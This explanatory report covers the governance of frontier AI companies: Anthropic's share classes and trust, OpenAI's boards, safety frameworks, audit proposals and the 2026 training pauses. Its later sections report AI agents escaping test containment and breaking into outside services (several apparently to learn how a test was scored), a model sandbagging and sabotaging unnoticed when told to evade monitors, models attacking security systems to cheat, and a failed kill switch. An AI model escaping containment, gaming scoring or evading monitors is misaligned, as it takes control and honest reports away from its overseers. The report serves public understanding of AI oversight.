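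Nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, which weakens the Foundation's control. Only the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. If the Foundation's board had wanted to discipline the company's directors, most of its members would have been voting on themselves. Kolter's committee was more detached from management. When OpenAI made it independent of executives in September 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The committee's power to halt a release is unusually explicit, but outsiders cannot tell whether the committee uses it. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

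OpenAI could also ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. A critic of its structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company did so because the structure was making it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company and to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's directors, who take most of the company's board seats themselves, the trustees work through directors they appoint.

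Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and others including the founders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
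| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, according to thezvi, so two of Anthropic's largest suppliers have almost no votes in the company. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

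Anthropic changed its balance of power in the months before it listed by adding the founders' share. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026), a newsletter for deal lawyers, compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no founders' share in the first. In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company was preparing extra votes to protect the founders from outside shareholders. People who bought shares in November knew the terms, but the change shows that a company can alter its control structure whenever the rules for amending it allow.

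Suppose investors propose a resolution against delaying any finished model by more than a month, and every Class A share is voted in favour. Those shares carry 49.9% of the votes. If a majority of the founders oppose the resolution, Founder LLC casts its 50.1% against and it fails. Any four of the seven founders are enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Each founder holds roughly 240 million Class A shares, including certain options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Based on the number of shares outstanding on the first day of trading, four founders therefore owned at most about 7% of the company, and all seven at most about an eighth.

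Selling more shares would not dilute the founders' majority, because the voting weight of Class F adjusts to stay at 50.1%. But the founders can lose control of a vote if they disagree. If one of them has left and the other six split evenly, the Class F votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, citing the final prospectus. If 70% of Class A votes were in favour, 70% of Class F votes would also count in favour, and the resolution would pass. No single founder, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, controls the 50.1%.

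### If the trust and the founders disagree over a release

Management decides whether to release a model, subject to the board. Shareholders don't normally vote on releases, so the founders' 50.1% doesn't decide them. If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, they couldn't forbid it themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

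The trustees have to act through the board. The directors they elected could vote to stop the release, and could dismiss Amodei if he defied them. If those directors sided with Amodei, the trustees could replace them and try again. The founders could not vote the trust's directors out, because Class F counts only in elections for the other seats. On paper, the trust should win a dispute over a single release.

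The trust has to fill its seats to hold a majority of the board, and in 2026 it left one empty for months. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that the trust's appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was appointed. Another of the trust's appointees resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October the trust still had only three of the board's six directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it.

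The founders and employees together may also be able to overrule the trust, according to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus. thezvi adds that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The prospectus's cover confirms that Class E shares vote on limited matters but does not list them, so this power is less certain than the founders' 50.1% or the trust's board majority. The founders and employees would most likely use it to change the trust's powers, since a shareholder vote on a particular release would be very unusual.

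Before the listing, Fortune described a "kill switch" by which a supermajority of investors could end the trust's role. But loops found that the charter at the time allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, and concluded that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement. In October that agreement was still private, as was a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint. The charter also gave the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so its directors would have time to object.

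If employees can indeed help to override the trust, they could help defeat Anthropic's directors through a formal vote, without threatening to resign as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, though they could still make that threat. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, describes seven founders who left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed united since. If the trust's directors dismissed one of them, the others might well leave too, taking much of the research staff with them. Before such a dismissal, the trustees would have to be very sure of their case, and employees would have to believe it.

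The board also has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. Both joined the board through the trust, so the founders do not oversee their own decisions there. Neither member is an AI researcher, so the committee will depend on management to explain what a model can do, though Narasimhan has useful experience from running a company that must decide whether drugs are safe enough to sell. thezvi makes a similar complaint about the trust as a whole, calling it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

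Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on the board committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Nasdaq normally allows only independent directors to handle these matters, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects a majority of the directors.

### When the founders leave

The founders' share has no expiry date, but it can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. That starts a further period of 450 days, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The remaining founders could therefore keep their majority for about a year and a half after most founders have left. Some other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the share.

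After that, Class A shareholders would decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not choose. The trust would keep its own seats, and the employees' Class E shares would expire. The board would split into three groups with three-year terms, so investors could replace only about a third of it in a normal year. This would slow down both hostile bidders and shareholders who want a more careful board.

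With the founders' votes gone, the trust would probably be the most powerful body in the company. Any check the founders and employees had placed on it would also be gone, and its trustees would still choose their own successors. Reuters reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to another holder, in which case directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. But those provisions give directors wide discretion, so the choice of directors would matter more than the provisions' wording.

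### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no separate owner to protect its mission. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended without one in 2021. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, runs one part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose management and board can overrule him. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together control just over half the votes. They can replace the whole board if they agree, and no trust or charity holds a seat on it.

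At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds about 60% of the votes, with a much smaller share of the company's value. Directors who opposed him on a release would know he could remove them. The Legal 500's newsletter reports that in the autumn of 2026 a lawsuit in the Court of Chancery challenged a change to Meta's shares meant to preserve his control. It also reports that Cloudflare's founders faced a similar case after trying to add such control seven years after their company listed. Anthropic avoided this problem by creating its founder share before it sold any shares to the public.

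Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but the company had dropped that status by May 2024. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026. Musk leads SpaceX and controls its shareholder votes, so any decision by SpaceX to restrain xAI would depend on him. The loss of benefit status also shows that a legal public purpose can do little to constrain a company when the person in control no longer wants it.

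*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with Zuckerberg's and Musk's, and with that of the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic's is closer to the Times's, because both companies sell shares to the public but let a body with a purpose besides profit choose most of the board. However, outsiders can judge how well the Times has served its purpose by reading the newspaper, which has a long record, while Anthropic's trust has made few public decisions apart from choosing directors.

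### Protection from investors, and entrenchment

Anthropic argues that investors should have so little power because caution costs money. Otherwise, a fund that disliked a six-month delay could campaign to replace the directors, or a rival could offer shareholders a high price for the company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the prospectus's warning that the founders' votes could make it harder to remove directors or force an unwanted merger. The prospectus also warns that the company may make decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term. Investors who bought shares after reading this have weak grounds to complain when the company slows down.

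This argument has some merit. An ordinary board would struggle to sustain a long delay if the commercial case for it seemed weak, because shareholders could elect new directors at the next annual meeting. Anthropic's shareholders could not do that, so its directors would have time to wait for test results or for other companies to fix their software. The founders have also pledged 80% of their shares to charity, according to the Straits Times report, which should make the share price matter less to them. But the fifth of his shares that Dario Amodei would keep was still worth about $5 billion at the end of November.

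However, the same votes protect founders who want to move too fast. For years, shareholders at Meta's annual meetings asked for more caution on children's safety. The company resisted, and Zuckerberg's votes meant he could ignore them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. Some of Anthropic's future shareholders may also want more caution, particularly funds with holdings in every industry that a dangerous model could damage.

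Founders have reasons to hurry that don't come from investors. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is central to Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also owes suppliers enormous sums whether or not it releases a model. Voting control removes investor pressure but leaves these other pressures in place. Whether voting control makes Anthropic more cautious depends mainly on what the founders believe and whether the trust is willing to oppose them when they are wrong.

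Anthropic's structure is better than Meta's in this respect because it spreads power over seven people who can disagree and has a separate body choose most of the board. A time limit would have reduced the remaining danger of entrenchment. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, recommends that companies end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing unless shareholders vote to extend them. For Anthropic, the seven years would end in November 2033. A vote then could return control to investors just as a costly delay became necessary, which is presumably why the founders would object. Without a time limit, though, three founders who stay on can preserve the arrangement for decades, and public shareholders will never get a vote on whether it has worked.

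## How does a company decide that a model is safe enough?

Most frontier AI companies have published a policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use or release. These policies are called frontier safety frameworks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version that December. Many other companies published theirs after promising to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires the largest developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

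### From a named harm to a decision

The frameworks differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. Staff name a harm that a model could help cause, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, and work out how it might happen.
2. They set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that harm would become much more likely.
3. They test whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If it has, they choose safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access and protecting the weights from theft.
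5. They judge how much risk remains with those safeguards in place.
6. An executive decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
7. The company records the evidence and its reasons, and publishes some of them.

The first step excludes many harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreversible. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals that killed 200 people would be too small to qualify, but it would count under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, whose threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI notes that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

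Testing can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a user may later draw it out with better prompts or tools. OpenAI therefore treats each test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The fifth step is the hardest. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) argues that AI companies should also state the largest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity. A company would then pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, if a model completed half of a set of realistic attacks, its safeguards might have to stop 99.9% of attempts to misuse it, and the company would pause if they stopped fewer. All twelve companies assessed scored below 25% for defining this limit, and their thresholds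 often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves its executives to decide what is sufficient.

A safety case can make this judgement easier to examine. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases usually rest on one of three claims: the model is unable to cause the harm, the safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try. As models improve, companies can no longer make the first claim and have to rely on the other two, which are harder to test. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Its Preparedness Framework requires a more modest document, in which staff list the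 ways a harm could happen, match each one to safeguards and assess the remaining risk.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold, from High to Critical

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. To reach the Critical level, a model must either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

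In December 2025, Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Astra reached Critical less than seven months later.

OpenAI's evidence came from automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had reported before. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws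 in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and the framework gives no number, so OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence was enough. It chose the cautious interpretation, but a company in a greater hurry could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same sentence.

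The company then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. These refusal rates could not justify release by themselves, because an attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further defences, including software that detects dangerous requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

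OpenAI also considered whether Astra might misbehave without a malicious user. Staff gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it found this mainly by instructing the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. But because monitoring had become less reliable, OpenAI's case for release depended more on Astra being unlikely to misbehave.

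### Who judged Astra safe enough

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and a report on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others. As with OpenAI's other decisions, the chief executive or a delegate can reject this advice, and the board can overrule their decision.

Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* says who made the decision or what the advisory group recommended. Outsiders therefore know much more about the test results than about whether anyone objected. Employees may know more, because the framework allows them to request a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information.

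It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule that work on a Critical model must stop until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After the August warning, OpenAI paused many Astra tasks but let others continue under stricter security. This may have been allowed, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. However, its Frontier Governance Framework describes treating a model as over a threshold when staff cannot rule out that it is. OpenAI's August post on pacing development describes stricter isolation and monitoring but gives no general standard for Critical models. Axios notes that most of the framework dates from 2023, when a Critical model was still hypothetical.

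After releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) continued to update its system card, the public report on the model's testing. On 22 September it added results from updated alignment tests, and a week later it added an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra. In November, OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical cybersecurity rating and offered it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

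### How five companies compare

The frameworks differ most in who has to agree before an executive can go ahead. The table describes them as of 2026 unless it gives an earlier date. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the entries on overruling are inferred from who controls the company.

| Company | Who decides | Internal deployment | Who can overrule | Who can amend the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
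| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Covers agents that are a substantial advance; High cyber models need safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Board | Chief executive or delegate, after the group's advice |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk reports include models in internal use | Board | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
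| Google DeepMind | Executives, with advice from internal review bodies; final authority unclear | Covered since a recent update | Alphabet's management and board | Google's management |
| Meta | Senior management | 2025 version called for a halt to development at the highest risk level; Meta has since weakened its pause pledge | Mark Zuckerberg, through his votes | Meta's management |
| xAI | Management; no procedure links a crossed threshold to a decision | No conditions for halting development in METR's 2025 count | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | xAI's management |

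The judgements about Google DeepMind's final authority and xAI's missing procedure come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, grades nine companies. The index recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would help, but less than it seems, because the leaders would still control who sits on the group, and members with insecure jobs might rarely use their veto.

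The index, which covered evidence up to 3 June 2026, also urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before staff started using a model widely. By September, OpenAI was requiring Astra and similar models to pass alignment tests before internal use. Its practice on this point appears to have moved ahead of both the index and its own 2025 framework.

None of the five companies needs outside permission to change its framework. OpenAI sends important changes to its Frontier Governance Framework to a board committee for oversight and publishes its reasons within 30 days. California's law requires any large developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons by the same deadline. A company can therefore weaken a rule that becomes burdensome, but it has to explain the change publicly.

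### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic did this with the best-known promise in any of the frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required particular safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to need safeguards that weren't ready, and to resume only once they were.

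Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also introduced a roadmap with public goals for safety work, and regular risk reports on how dangerous the company's models are and how well its safeguards work.

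Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would do little good. It argued that if careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will no longer be able to study the strongest models. Anthropic added that its thresholds had proved hard to apply because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. Some safeguards for the highest levels, such as protecting model weights from the best-equipped state hackers, might also be impossible without government help. The company had hoped its example would lead to regulation, but governments had moved slowly.

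The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the retreat by several companies as a "moving goalpost" that had undermined frameworks across the industry, and the index recommended that Anthropic restore its pledge. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* magazine that the change showed how poorly prepared society was. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

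Anthropic is probably right that a unilateral pause of many months would achieve little if its rivals were close behind. But the old pledge also gave worried employees and directors a published rule to point to, which executives could only have broken openly. Under the new policy, executives must judge whether Anthropic has a significant lead, and they have a strong commercial incentive to believe that their rivals are close. Anthropic's later delay of a training run shows that it can slow down without a rule, but is weak evidence of what it would do if a delay were far more expensive.

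The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of them.

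On 1 December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on common capability limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds one. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reports that OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower is better: a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. A numerical limit would be harder to argue about than a phrase like "many" critical systems, and a shared one would not penalise the most cautious company.

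Perplexity is not a very good measure of danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. However, OpenAI's suggested test for the first limit, whether people can still monitor the model, addresses the problem it found in Astra.

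### Separating the people who take risks from those who check them

Researchers have borrowed a different remedy from banks, airlines and nuclear plants, which separate the people who take a risk from those who check it. In a common version, a named manager owns each major risk and must keep it within agreed limits. A chief risk officer, who does not run products or research, challenges these managers and can take a disagreement to the board. A board committee oversees both. Internal auditors check whether the arrangement works in practice and report directly to the board.

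The owner of cyber risk at an AI company might be the head of the team that trains the model, who knows the model best but also wants to finish it. The chief risk officer would examine the team's tests and could argue for a delay. The auditors would review the process rather than reassess the model. They would check whether the team had reported all its results, whether the chief risk officer had seen them in time, and whether anyone had acted on earlier warnings.

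In a study of twelve companies by Stelling and colleagues, seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median company scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on the second measure, and no other company scored above 25%. Anthropic calls the role Responsible Scaling Officer and in 2024 gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He had the standing to stop a model, but a bank's chief risk officer would not usually also run the work that creates the risk.

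Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide what the auditors would inspect into three levels:

| Level | What auditors would inspect | How fast the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do, and whether refusals and filters hold up under attack | Fast, as attackers find new methods | High |
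| Surrounding systems | Access to unreleased models, protection of weights, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who may approve or override a release, whether warnings reach the right people, and how the board supervises | Slowest | Low |

At OpenAI, a model audit might repeat the tests of Astra's refusals with new ways of getting around them. In a systems audit, auditors could set off a false alarm and see whether staff stopped the work within 30 minutes. A governance audit would check what the Safety Advisory Group recommended on Astra and whether the chief executive followed it. The governance audit would be fairly cheap and would cover what OpenAI has left out of its public account, but a company that audited only its governance could keep excellent records and still have an unsafe model.

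Timing is a serious problem for auditors. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases in a row. They suggest checking fast-changing things more often than stable ones and doing quick special reviews when something important happens. They also favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, since employees are easier to trust with secrets and outsiders depend less on the company for their careers.

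Letting auditors see code, logs and test results creates another way for this information to leak. A company can reduce this risk by giving different auditors different levels of access, or by having them work in a secure room from which they can't remove files. Keeping auditors independent is harder in a company whose founders choose most of the senior staff. An internal auditor also can't block a release. But auditors would give directors a source of information besides the managers they are supposed to supervise, which matters only if the directors are willing to act on it.

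### What the independent grades measure

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

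Young companies can be expected to fall short of standards from aviation and nuclear power, which took decades to develop, but most also fall well short of the best practices of their peers. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best existing practices would earn 75%. Companies have little excuse for this gap, since appointing a risk officer or setting up an audit team requires no scientific breakthrough.

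The study also found almost no provision for discovering dangers that a company had not already listed. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Such wording lets managers adapt to new situations, but it leaves outsiders unable to predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, risk assessment and information sharing. The panel used American school grades, on a scale that runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The grades for the five companies compared above were:

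| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |

Existential safety, which covers plans for keeping far more capable AI under control, was the weakest area. The reviewers also found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. Two groups using different methods both ranked Anthropic first and found similar weaknesses. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they hadn't relied on many of the same public documents.

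Both gradings reward companies for what they write down and disclose. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was, and that a company may not do what its framework promises. A company could raise its score considerably by promising an audit team, even if it never gave the team any work, and a company with careful engineers but a vague framework would score badly.

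The index comes closer to measuring what companies do, because it also considers safety tests, known incidents and how companies responded. But the panel relied on public material and the companies' own survey answers, and only five of the nine companies responded to the survey. Some of the indicators have little to do with how a company handles a dangerous model. One gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

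The index appeared in July 2026 and ranked OpenAI second overall and first in risk assessment. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. California has since sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court has yet to test that claim, and a C is not a high grade. But a grader reading OpenAI's framework in June could not have known whether the test environment would contain the agents. To find out, someone would have had to inspect the environment itself and report the findings to the board before the test began.

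## What did companies do in 2026 when caution cost them time?

OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July 2026 led to the first of several training pauses that year. OpenAI paused again in September and then shelved a new model. Anthropic paused some work in the summer and later delayed the training of its next model. Each decision gave rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so these decisions are the best available evidence of what a frontier developer does when caution slows it down.

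### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

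On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend the monitoring. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, after setting stricter requirements for the training environment, but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. Fortune reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

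OpenAI was also slowing Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra played no part in the breach and that OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily. The two slowdowns overlapped, so outsiders can't tell how much delay OpenAI would have accepted without the breach.

The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and would stop running them with tools, which rules out most of their work as agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the pause to a model that had escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, and that a kill switch failed. The Associated Press instead linked it to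 agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so it alone would decide how long the pause lasted. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that the pause had a "real competitive cost". This is plausible, but outsiders can't tell from it how many weeks or sales the company lost.

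On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had released that month. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October, but that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. KTVU reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, but did not name the executive who made the decision. Shelving the model probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have a month earlier, because customers could already use the first Astra. By 22 November, less than two months later, OpenAI was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 and a still newer internal model.

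### Anthropic's pauses and its November delay

Anthropic's longest delay came before any of these incidents, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. Amodei later estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic could presumably still use Mythos in its own research, so the delay would have hurt its sales more than its progress.

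On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. A month later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), described the pause more narrowly, saying that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and halted cyber evaluations by outside firms. A headline about a training pause can therefore refer to a small part of a company's training.

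Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model's behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei denying that any incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

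Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now transferring more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people are about 2% of the roughly 5,300 Anthropic employed in September, but presumably a much larger share of its researchers. If they stay in their new jobs, the transfers could slow the company for longer than the six-week delay. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The number of fixes suggests that the delay had a real purpose, but also that earlier models were trained on much less secure systems.

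### How the 14-day wait works

Anthropic's third measure is the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help make later models more capable. Staff may use the new model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. He also wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The wait sets research back by less than two weeks because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the previous model doubles their unassisted speed and the new one would triple it. In 14 days with the previous model, they do 28 days' worth of unassisted work. With the new model, they would have done the same work in a little over nine days, so the wait sets them back by less than five days. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would set them back by 30 days.

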